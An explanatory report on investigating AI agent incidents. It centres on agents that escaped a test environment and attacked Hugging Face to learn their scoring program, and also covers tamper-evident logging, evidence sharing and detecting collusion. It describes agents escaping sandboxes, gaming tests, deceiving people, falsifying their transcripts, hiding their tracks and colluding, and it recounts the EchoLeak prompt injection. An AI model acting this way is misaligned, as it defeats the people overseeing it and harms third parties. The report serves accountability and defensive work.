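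The chain of thought is the most direct evidence. The reasoning in the transcripts suggested a different motive from the one given in early accounts of the attack, which said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and listed every reason it could find for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
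|---|---|
| Learn how the scoring program worked, or reach it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Get shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Get the target of their own test reset | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

*From METR. An agent could have several reasons.*

The analyst found an average of 3.7 reasons per agent, so the table barely separates the motives. When the analyst had to choose one main reason, it picked the scoring program for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and say the two reasons were often hard to tell apart.

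The agents' reasoning is better evidence of what they knew. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, so misreading their instructions can't be why they joined it. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the assignment.

The agents also made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, which they seemed to assume the scoring program would not read. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. If so, agents from a developer that does train on chains of thought might be less candid in their reasoning.

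Even when an agent's reasoning is candid, its motive can be unclear. One agent had agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances in the test but give the others useful information. It then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. In its reasoning, the first agent mentioned the value to the others, fairness, consistency and a duty to obey the collective. It may have been generous, obedient or responding to pressure. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training could have produced the same behaviour whatever reasons the agent gave.

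### Telling confusion from intent

In July, METR proposed letting investigators run the models themselves, both in the original situation and in similar ones. Changing the situation can separate explanations that fit the original run equally well. For example, it could help investigators work out why an agent told a colleague that a meeting was cancelled when its own calendar showed it going ahead.

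| Change to the situation | If the agent was confused | If it meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar shows the meeting more clearly | The false report becomes rarer | It stays as common |
| The agent no longer gains from a cancellation | It stays as common | It becomes rarer |
| The recipient can check with the organiser at once | It stays as common | It becomes rarer, or the agent offers a better excuse |

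*What each explanation predicts when investigators rerun the agent.*

No single row is conclusive. An agent that has only learned that saying "cancelled" gets meetings booked might also say it less often when it has nothing to gain, even if it has no idea what the recipient believes. The last row is the most informative because only the chance of being caught changes. An agent that changes its behavior in response is probably taking into account what the other side can find out.

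For the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could tell the agents that nobody would read their transcripts, remove the messages from their peers, or explicitly forbid them to touch outside systems. If the agents still attacked after being forbidden, it would be hard to attribute the attack to vague instructions. Investigators could also give the agents a chance to do something worse, since METR wanted to know whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

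Such experiments can go wrong if the agent recognises that it is in a test. They should therefore stay close to the real incident, ideally starting from a real transcript. METR seems to share this preference, since it put little weight on synthetic demonstrations when it assessed how AI agents misbehave (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). It found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The attack on Hugging Face broadly fits these findings, since the agents were trying to get a passing score.

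To find out where a motive came from, investigators have to look at the model's training. The Decoder reports that METR asked for permission to run AI classifiers over the training data, which would show how often the model had done similar things before and whether training had rewarded them. A stronger but very expensive test is to retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expected a full investigation along these lines to take weeks or months.

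After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model and withdrew it from research use. It told the investigators that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Withdrawing the model may have been a sensible precaution, but about 95% of the attackers ran on it. Unless OpenAI restores it under controlled conditions, nobody can rerun those agents to find out whether a clear prohibition, a solvable task or the absence of other agents would have stopped them.

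## What agent logs must contain, and how tampering can be made visible

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to estimate when agents had acted, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. Operators decide long before an incident what to record, how long to keep it and who can change it, and those decisions determine what investigators can later establish.

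### What an investigator needs to know

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the records that would reveal them. Some causes lie in the system, such as its training, its standing instructions or a fault in its harness. Others lie in the situation, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden commands. The agent may also have overlooked or misunderstood information, made a bad decision or carried out a decision badly.

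Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data. The public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for its user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs.

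The same approach works for Professor Alvarez's deleted appointment.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Identity of each agent and its principal | Which agent sent the false report, and for whom? |
| Model, harness version and settings | Which system would investigators have to rerun? |
| Instructions | Did the principal tell the agent to lie, or tell it something false? |
| Messages | What exactly did the sender claim, and did the recipient ask for proof? |
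| Chain of thought, if the model writes one | Did the recipient notice that nobody had verified the claim? |
| Tool calls and their results | Had the sender's calendar just shown the meeting as confirmed? |
| Approvals | Did the professor agree to the deletion? |
| Exact times | Did the deletion come before or after the organiser's reply? |
| Identifiers shared between systems | Which entry in the sender's log matches this entry in the recipient's? |

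*Records that would help after a false cancellation. Most come from the list by Ezell and colleagues.*

Investigators need to know which model version an agent used at each step, because it can switch models while working, as the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh reportedly did. To rerun a step, they also need settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it. An entry that reads "event deleted" is of little use without a record of what the event was.

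Ordinary logs often leave out people's roles. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that they usually cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, versions and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Under that standard, records of security-critical actions should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

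Logs are harder to combine when the agents belong to different organisations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that existing audit models assume one application and one transaction. Suppose the student's server has a clock that runs three minutes fast. Its log shows the false report leaving at 14:05, while the professor's log shows it arriving at 14:02. If every message carries an identifier that both logs record, and every reply includes the identifier of the message it answers, investigators can put the exchange in order without trusting either clock. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a protocol for this kind of tracing between agents, but leaves its formal specification to future work.

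### What the law requires

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares several official rules on logging and describes the EU's AI Act as the most explicit about what logs are for. In China, a national standards committee tells operators of large models to log system and user activity. The country's computer emergency team recommends complete audit logs for OpenClaw, the harness that Chugh and colleagues used in their scheduling experiments.

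Under Article 12, the central logging duty in the AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires providers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially those on data protection, can change this period.

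None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Under the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026), systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

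An agent that only arranges Professor Alvarez's meetings would probably not count as high-risk, so these articles would not require anyone to keep its logs. Even for high-risk systems, the Act leaves the log's contents largely open. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. *Agentic process evidence* notes that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's session.

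The EU AI Act leaves the detailed specification to the European standards bodies, but the official request to those bodies refers them back to the Act, an arrangement that *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) finds circular. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 as a reference for operational logs. Article 12 of the Act does not require two organisations' agents to use matching identifiers.

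A log can therefore meet the legal requirement and still be of little use to an investigator. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a bare log may fail to support human oversight. Article 12 also does not mention tampering, but a compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers whether the operator would detect changed or deleted entries and attempts to interfere with the logging system. It also covers whether the log identifies any outside AI components and their versions.

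### How long to keep the records

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an incident needs investigation. They suggest longer periods for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. In 2025, they reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

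Some incidents have taken longer than thirty days to discover. Outside researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki about three months after the first ones, and Wikimedia reported in October on activity from around May. Those agents were OpenAI's own, so limits on customer data would not have applied to them. But a customer's agent could go unnoticed for as long, and the two-year period helps only if somebody detects the violation before the ordinary logs expire.

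The cost of storing logs depends mainly on what the operator keeps. A million conversations a day, at 10,000 tokens each and about four bytes per token, produce 40 gigabytes of text a day, or about 7 terabytes in six months. That fits on one large hard drive. If each conversation also includes 50 one-megabyte browser screenshots, six months of records take up about 9,000 terabytes.

Privacy is a stronger reason to delete text. Six months of complete logs from the professor's agent would show her movements in more detail than five students could learn by asking about one weekday each, and a stalker who obtained the logs could track her without using any agents. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by role and keeping only the evidence an investigation needs. The last rule is hard to follow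 because nobody knows in advance which harmless-looking question will matter. A reasonable compromise would be to keep times, identifiers and tool actions longer than the full text of conversations, with the option of preserving everything once somebody reports a problem.

Regulators may be able to force such preservation. The amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office order the operators it supervises to retain data it needs to check their compliance, though an order works only if it reaches them before they delete the data.

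### A hash chain with three entries

A complete log is still poor evidence if someone can rewrite it unnoticed. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their transcripts, and most of the agents tested in a 2026 study by Qin, Schmotz and colleagues altered their own records. More frequent audits may not solve the problem. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which more audits deter some violations but encourage more thorough concealment of the rest. The prediction is theoretical, but it is a good reason to protect the records before adding audits.

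The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a very different one. For a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry k = H(hash of entry k−1, followed by entry k)

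The table shows three entries from the log of Professor Alvarez's agent, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The agent ignored the organiser's reply. Its operator later wants to hide this by changing entry 2 so that it records that the organiser confirmed the cancellation.

| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A student's agent reports that a meeting is cancelled | 7c1e | 7c1e |
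| 2 | The organiser's agent replies that it is going ahead | b094 | e83d |
| 3 | The professor's agent deletes the meeting | 52fa | 0d67 |

If the operator changes only the text, entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash, b094. If the operator replaces that hash with e83d, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash, 52fa, depends on b094. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working logger of this kind, with a program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

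An operator who controls the whole log can recalculate entry 3 as well. The chain is then consistent but ends in 0d67, so only someone who knows the chain used to end in 52fa can detect the change. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid chain, which ends in b094. As *AuthGuard-R* points out, a hash chain alone does not stop an attacker from deleting the log or replacing it with a new one.

### Finding one entry among a million

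An auditor who checks an early entry against the last hash of a chain has to recalculate every later hash. In a log of a million entries, verifying one message can require a million 32-byte hashes, or 32 megabytes of data.

A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The logger hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root.

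In a log of eight entries, someone can prove that entry 3 belongs to the log by supplying three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (about 2^20) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

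Certificate Transparency already uses this technique to protect much of the web. Its public Merkle-tree logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same idea to agents' actions, explains that these logs also supply consistency proofs. An auditor can use such a proof to check that today's log extends yesterday's without changing the older entries.

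Merkle trees also help with privacy, because an operator can prove that one entry is genuine without revealing the text of the others. But if an entry can only be "free" or "busy", a reader can hash both words and see which matches. To prevent this, the logger can add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it. The operator can later delete an entry's text and random value but keep the hash, and the rest of the log will still verify.

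### Why somebody else should hold the last hash

A digital signature shows who vouched for a log. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the operator signs the hash 52fa and sends it to the student's operator, the signer can't later present the version ending in 0d67 without contradicting its own signature. But if the signed hash never leaves the signer's computers, the signer can sign the new version instead.

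*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same criticism of AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service. CloudTrail protects log files with hashes, but its users have to trust Amazon, which doesn't work if Amazon is a party to a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore stores a hash of its log on a blockchain, a public ledger that the operator can't rewrite alone. A timestamping service, a public log or the other agent's operator could also hold the hash.

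Log entries are unprotected until the next anchor. If an agent writes an entry every five seconds and its operator anchors the log once an hour, someone could rewrite up to 720 recent entries. *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk uses, but only at the end of a mission in low-risk simulations.

Anchoring makes changes to earlier log entries detectable, but an attacker who takes over the logger can still write false entries from then on. The logger should therefore run outside the agent's reach and record tool calls where they take place, rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

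### PeerReview and its witnesses

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) combines hash chains, signatures and outside custody in a system for computers whose owners don't trust one another. Each computer keeps a hash chain of everything it sends and receives. When it sends a message, it attaches a signed hash that commits the sender to its log up to that point. The recipient logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own. Neither side can then deny the exchange or invent a message that the other never signed.

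A node might try to keep two logs. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server that has ten units of a resource but grants eight to one client and five to another at the same time. Each client sees a valid reply, and the server can show each one a log that omits the other client. PeerReview detects this by assigning every node a set of witnesses, other nodes that collect its signed hashes. The witnesses request the stretch of log between the earliest and latest hash and check that all the other hashes lie on the same chain, which they would not if the node had kept two logs.

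The witnesses also check the node's behaviour by running a reference copy of its software on the inputs from the log and comparing the outputs. Any difference proves a fault, and other nodes can verify the proof themselves. A node that doesn't answer may be dishonest or just slow, so the witnesses mark it as suspected until it responds.

PeerReview guarantees that if a node's fault affects a correct node, even indirectly, every correct node will eventually either have proof against at least one of the faulty nodes involved or suspect it permanently. It also guarantees that no correct node will ever be proven faulty or remain suspected forever. These guarantees require unforgeable signatures, messages that eventually arrive, software that always gives the same output for the same input, and at least one correct node in each group of a node and its witnesses.

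In one test on an email system, three faulty nodes replied that a stored item did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. Replay can catch such a reply because correct software with the same log would have returned the item.

However, PeerReview can't check claims about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Nobody can refute that report without another station or a satellite image. Likewise, PeerReview can't check whether a report that a meeting is cancelled is false.

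PeerReview also misses faults that only the colluding nodes can observe. Haeberlen and colleagues consider these of little practical relevance, because the faulty nodes appear to behave correctly towards everyone else. That is reasonable for a file server but not for stalking, where five students' agents can do harm by asking the professor's agent five questions that all follow the rules. PeerReview likewise misses actions that follow the rules but defeat their purpose. If the rules allow an assistant to decline any meeting time, witnesses would find nothing wrong with one that declined them all.

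### Replaying a language model

Replay is harder with a language model because its output is partly random. PeerReview would handle this by storing the random number generator's seed, so that the replay repeats the same random choices.

A stored seed is not always enough to reproduce a model's output, because computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps only four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1000 twice, it rounds back to 1000 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A language model performs a huge number of such additions, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the computer is processing. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks. Everything after that token may then differ too.

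If replaying an untampered log produced a different token once in every 10,000 on average, a replay of 5,000 tokens would match the original about 61% of the time, and a replay of a million tokens would almost never match. PeerReview treats any difference as proof of a fault, so it would wrongly flag nearly every honest agent with a long transcript.

Operators can make models more reproducible by fixing the order of calculations, though this usually makes them slower. Auditors can also check the recorded output token by token instead of regenerating the whole text. They give the model the recorded input and the recorded output up to a certain token, check which token it would choose next, and then continue from the recorded token even if the two differ, so that one difference does not affect the rest of the check.

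Auditors then need a threshold, since a few mismatches are normal. For example, suppose a rerun disagrees with one recorded token in 10,000 when the log is accurate, and one in 20 when the operator has substituted a cheaper model. A 2,000-token message would then show about 0.2 mismatches on average in the first case and 100 in the second. The same test can reveal a changed prompt. If an operator deletes an instruction to lie from the log, the model may be unlikely to write the recorded lie when rerun. But the operator could replace the instruction with innocent-looking text that makes the lie likely again.

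The auditor needs access to the right version of the model, which its developer may keep secret or have withdrawn. PeerReview mentions trusted hardware as another way to detect changes to a node's software, but this requires special equipment, a trusted operating system and an organisation to certify both. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of resellers that rebrand a developer's agent or substitute a cheaper model. It proposes a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks an agent's recorded actions as coming from a particular source.

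Even an exact replay would prove less about a language model than about a file server. A file server's reference software defines correct behaviour, so any output that differs from the reference output is a fault. A language model that lied the first time may repeat the lie word for word in the replay. The match would show that the operator had not altered the record or swapped the model, but the auditor would still have to judge whether the agent had behaved properly.

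### What the protection costs

Hashing adds little overhead. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) measured a Merkle-tree logger for small networked devices such as sensors. *Right to History* cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach on the size of proofs for very large logs. Signatures and witnesses add more overhead, as the PeerReview tests show.

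| Protection | System tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree | Logger for small devices | More than 130,000 entries a second, with under 5 MB of memory at 100,000 records |
| Proof from a tamper-evident log | Log of 80 million events | 3 KB |
| Signed messages | File server, 2007 | About 1.5 milliseconds per request |
| Two witnesses that replay everything | File server, 2007 | Capacity fell to about one-third |
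| Five witnesses | Email system, 2007 | Traffic per node rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits a second |

*Figures from *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, *Right to History* and Haeberlen and colleagues.*

None of these figures comes from a language-model agent, but hashing and signing would probably slow one down very little. A thousand agents each writing ten entries a second would use less than a tenth of the Merkle logger's measured capacity. If an agent takes two seconds to produce a message, an extra 1.5 milliseconds adds less than 0.1% to that time.

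Full replay by two witnesses would roughly triple the computation, because each would rerun every model call. Checking recorded tokens is more efficient than generating them again, because the computer can process many at once. Operators could also limit replay to a random sample or to disputed messages. PeerReview can similarly reduce its overhead by checking less. To catch every observable fault, its nodes must exchange a number of messages that grows with the square of the network's size, which limits the system to hundreds of nodes. If a small chance of missing a fault is acceptable, the number of messages grows only logarithmically and the system can be much larger.

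### What an intact log can miss

Suppose both operators sign their logs, exchange hashes after every message and keep everything for six months. If a student's agent passes on the student's false claim that a meeting was cancelled, the logs will show exactly where the claim entered the conversation and that the agent did not invent it, but they will not show that it was a lie.

A log also omits whatever its designers did not set it up to record. If the harness records tool calls but not their results, investigators can see that the agent checked a calendar but not what it found there. Ezell and colleagues mention that a browser agent's screenshots may not reveal a permission the user gave in an earlier session. Hashing can't expose such gaps, because a hash chain is consistent even if an event was never logged. PeerReview's signed receipts expose an agent that omits a message it exchanged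 with an honest counterpart, but not one that omits its private reasoning or a phone call between two principals.

Agents can also communicate outside the systems that keep the protected logs, as they did on the German wiki. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* describes the security firm Asymmetric Security's analysis of OpenAI agents that got into Australian government websites. The agents created temporary email inboxes and opened private web analytics accounts that concealed their searches. Asymmetric could not tell whether the agents meant to cover their tracks. One inbox was set to delete itself after 48 hours, and after that investigators could have recovered only the messages that another system had copied.

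## How evidence and sanctions can cross trust boundaries

Even when all the logs of an incident survive intact, they usually belong to different owners. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, Hugging Face had its server records, and the outside services the agents had passed through had other records.

Each owner has reasons to keep its part of the evidence private. The log of Professor Alvarez's agent contains messages from students who have nothing to do with a dispute over one cancelled meeting. Prompts and reasoning can reveal how a developer builds its models, and OpenAI limited what METR could quote, to protect its own intellectual property. A log that explains a failure can also help anyone who sues over it. Attack logs contain passwords and working exploits, so careless sharing can lead to another break-in.

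### What Hugging Face could establish alone

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker had got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. The company recognised the work of AI agents but did not know which model they ran on. It informed law enforcement and continued its own reconstruction of the intrusion.

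By late July, Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters and spread over four and a half days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of how it recovered them. The agents had taken over a program on a third party's machine and run the attack from there. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that Modal, a cloud provider, hosted the machine. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine, then matched the commands in them with its own platform's records.

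The matching matters because the agents had administrator control of the outside machine and could have altered its logs. If those logs contain a request for a file and Hugging Face's server recorded sending the same file at the same moment, the two records support each other. Actions that left no trace at Hugging Face are less certain. The recovered logs were also incomplete.

The agents averaged one recovered action every 22 seconds. On the busiest day, 11 July, there were 7,677 recovered actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. An analyst who spent two minutes on each of the 17,600 recovered actions would need about 73 eight-hour days. Most of that time would go on dead ends, because the successful route lay among thousands of failed attempts, according to Hugging Face, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack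 postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

Hugging Face therefore used AI for the analysis too. It first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it submitted. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it, so running the analysis itself also avoided the risk of sending the logs to the company responsible. Hugging Face does not mention this advantage.

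| Question | What Hugging Face found | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agents get in? | Through two weaknesses in its data processing | How they had first escaped OpenAI's test environment |
| Who ran them? | Unknown on 16 July | OpenAI, using two of its models |
| How many took part? | Its summary describes a single agent | About 700, coordinating on a message board |
| Where did they get their first credentials? | Which credentials they had taken from its systems | An agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and shared them on the board |
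| What did they want? | Probably the solutions to their test, it inferred once it knew about the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, judging by their reasoning |

*From Schneier, Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR.*

Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack without OpenAI, but it could not reliably count the attackers or explain their motives. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, concluded that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. That is a reasonable reading of the commands, but only the transcripts showed why the agents wanted access.

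The replaced credentials and the OpenAI server name let the two companies connect their investigations on 20 July without exchanging full logs. OpenAI says both had also found the same account at an outside storage service. The credentials are the strongest of these links because long random strings do not appear in two places by chance, whereas an attacker can write any server name.

### Seven ways to share evidence

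The companies were cooperating by then, and both wanted the stolen credentials out of use. Parties that distrust each other more can choose from several methods.

| Method | What others see | What it can prove | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching signed records | Each side's record of their shared messages | Who sent what to whom | Signatures and common identifiers from the start |
| Selective disclosure | Chosen log entries | That the entries belong to an unaltered log | A hash of the log that an outsider already holds |
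| Neutral custodian | Only what the custodian reports | Whatever the custodian can check | An outsider whom both sides trust |
| Supervised on-site access | Everything within the agreed scope, for a few visitors | Whatever the visitors can check | The owner's consent, and time |
| Joint computation | The agreed result | The correct answer, if the inputs are honest | A precise question and compatible data |
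| Zero-knowledge proof | That a statement is true | A precise fact about a fixed log | A log fixed in advance and a lot of computing |
| Legal compulsion | Whatever a court or authority orders | What the documents show | Legal power over the owner |

Signed messages, court orders and escrow agents are long-established. METR's visits to OpenAI are a recent example of supervised access. Selective disclosure is in use for digital identity documents, where it lets a person prove they are over 18 without showing their date of birth. For agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, proposes letting one agent prove that its principal has enough money without revealing the balance. It also proposes joining signed log segments from different organisations through a shared identity system, although a signed record can still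 be false.

Selective disclosure lets the log's owner leave out the entries that matter, so the other side should ask for a continuous stretch of the log or for every entry that meets a stated condition. A custodian can check for omissions but needs to be independent. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so Hugging Face had no reason to treat it as neutral.

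A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind person has two balls that are identical except for colour. They hide the balls behind their back, swap them or not, and ask a friend whether they swapped. A friend who can see the colours is always right, while one who is bluffing has a one-in-two chance each time and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The colour-blind person becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning either colour.

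The same principle could let an operator prove that none of the 5,000 outgoing messages in a log went to a particular address, without showing the messages. Some digital currencies use such proofs to hide payments. The proofs would be less useful for questions like whether the agents colluded, because nobody has defined collusion precisely enough. They also cover only the log, so a message that the operator never recorded would not affect the proof.

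Legal compulsion is the only method in the table that works on an unwilling owner, but it is slow and does not extend across borders. It can also expose far more information than the dispute requires.

### Testing for collusion without exchanging logs

Suppose two delivery firms have agents that bid for jobs on an online marketplace, and each agent bids either high or low on each job. After 200 jobs, the marketplace suspects that the agents have been coordinating. The firms cannot simply exchange logs, because the logs contain their costs and customers, and sharing pricing data with a competitor may itself break competition law.

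Each firm first gives the marketplace a hash of its complete log, so that it can't change the log later without detection. The firms then check whether their agents used any of the same outside websites or accounts. Ordinary hashes would not keep the lists private, because a firm could hash likely addresses itself. Instead, each firm converts every address into a number h and raises it to a secret power, a for one firm and b for the other. They exchange the results and each applies its own power to the other's list. Since

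(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

an address on both lists ends up as the same number, while the others look random. The firms do this with remainders after division by a very large number, which makes it impractical to work backwards to the address. Say they find 212 shared addresses, of which 210 are maps, weather services and the like. The other two are a public notes page and a file storage account.

Next, they count how often the bids matched. If a high bid counts as 1 and a low bid as −1, the product of the two bids, xy, is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ. A helper that never sees the bids can make the calculation private:

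1. For each job, the helper picks random numbers a and b and splits their product into two random parts, so that c₁ + c₂ = ab. It gives a and c₁ to the first firm, and b and c₂ to the second.
2. The first firm sends x − a to the second, which sends back y − b. Neither can work out the other's bid without knowing the number subtracted from it.
3. The first firm calculates a(y − b) + c₁, and the second calculates y(x − a) + c₂. Together these make xy.

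Each firm adds up its results over all 200 jobs, and the firms exchange only these two totals. They again use remainders so that no one can learn anything from the masked numbers. If the two totals add up to 120, the agents matched on 160 jobs and differed on 40.

If the agents chose independently and at random, they would match about 100 times, and 160 matches would be practically impossible. But if copies of the same model match on 75% of such jobs without contact, 160 or more matches would occur about 6% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of collusion.

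Each firm can then show an examiner only the log entries that involve the two unusual addresses, with proof that the entries belong to the original log. The agents were communicating if one wrote its planned bids on the notes page and the other read them a minute before bidding, but probably not if both only downloaded a table of fuel prices.

The arithmetic does not force the firms to enter true data. The marketplace can check the bids against its own records, but it has no record of the websites the agents visited, so two firms that profit from collusion could both leave out the notes page. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that the shared rules should make monitoring compulsory, because collusion usually benefits the organisations running the agents at the expense of consumers. The test would also find no shared address if the agents had colluded tacitly.

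Joint computation is practical for simpler questions. Danish farmers used it in 2008 to trade sugar-beet contracts without revealing their bids, and employers in Boston have used it to compare men's and women's pay. Using it to test agents' logs for collusion is still a proposal.

### Deciding what happened

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations agree in advance who will arbitrate disputes, what evidence will count and how long either side has to cancel a large transaction. Otherwise, each principal can insist that its own agent behaved correctly, leaving the dispute unresolved.

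In one of the framework's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. An arbitrator can establish this from when the limit changed and when the deal was made, without determining what either agent believed. The arbitrator still needs a rule about who bears the loss, and a sensible one might be that a seller can rely on an authorisation until it receives notice of a change.

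More severe responses should require stronger evidence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes extra scrutiny for a weak suspicion, limits on communication for a stronger one, and sanctions only when confidence is high. This reduces the harm from false alarms, which can outnumber real ones when violations are rare. If one alarm in 12 is real, banning every flagged agent would ban 11 innocent agents for each guilty one. Pausing them briefly while somebody checks would do the innocent agents much less harm.

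### Whom a penalty deters

Economists usually describe deterrence as a comparison. Misconduct does not pay if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain

Suppose a firm can earn $100,000 by letting its agent collude. If it has a 10% chance of being fined $500,000, the expected fine is $50,000, so collusion is profitable. Collusion becomes unprofitable if the chance rises to 25%, which makes the expected fine $125,000, or if the chance stays at 10% and the fine rises to $1.2 million, which makes it $120,000.

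When agents collude across trust boundaries, a firm is penalized only if someone notices the collusion, traces it to the firm and proves it. The chance of a penalty is the product of the chances of these three steps. If those are 40%, 50% and 50%, the overall chance is 10%. Identification good enough to make tracing certain would double it to 20%, and would deter as much as doubling the fine.

Fining honest firms by mistake weakens deterrence, because a firm that may be fined anyway has less to lose by colluding. If honest firms have a 4% chance of a $1.2 million fine, their expected fine is $48,000. Colluding raises it by only $72,000, which is less than the $100,000 gain.

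This calculation assumes that someone weighs the fine before acting. A principal who tells an agent to lie can weigh it, as can a company deciding how carefully to supervise its agents. But a fine imposed months later does not affect an agent whose run has ended, unless its developer changes the model or its instructions.

Developers can build penalties into training. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared when it was high. But the rule applied automatically every time, so the programs were certain to be caught. It would also penalise an honest seller with a better and more expensive product.

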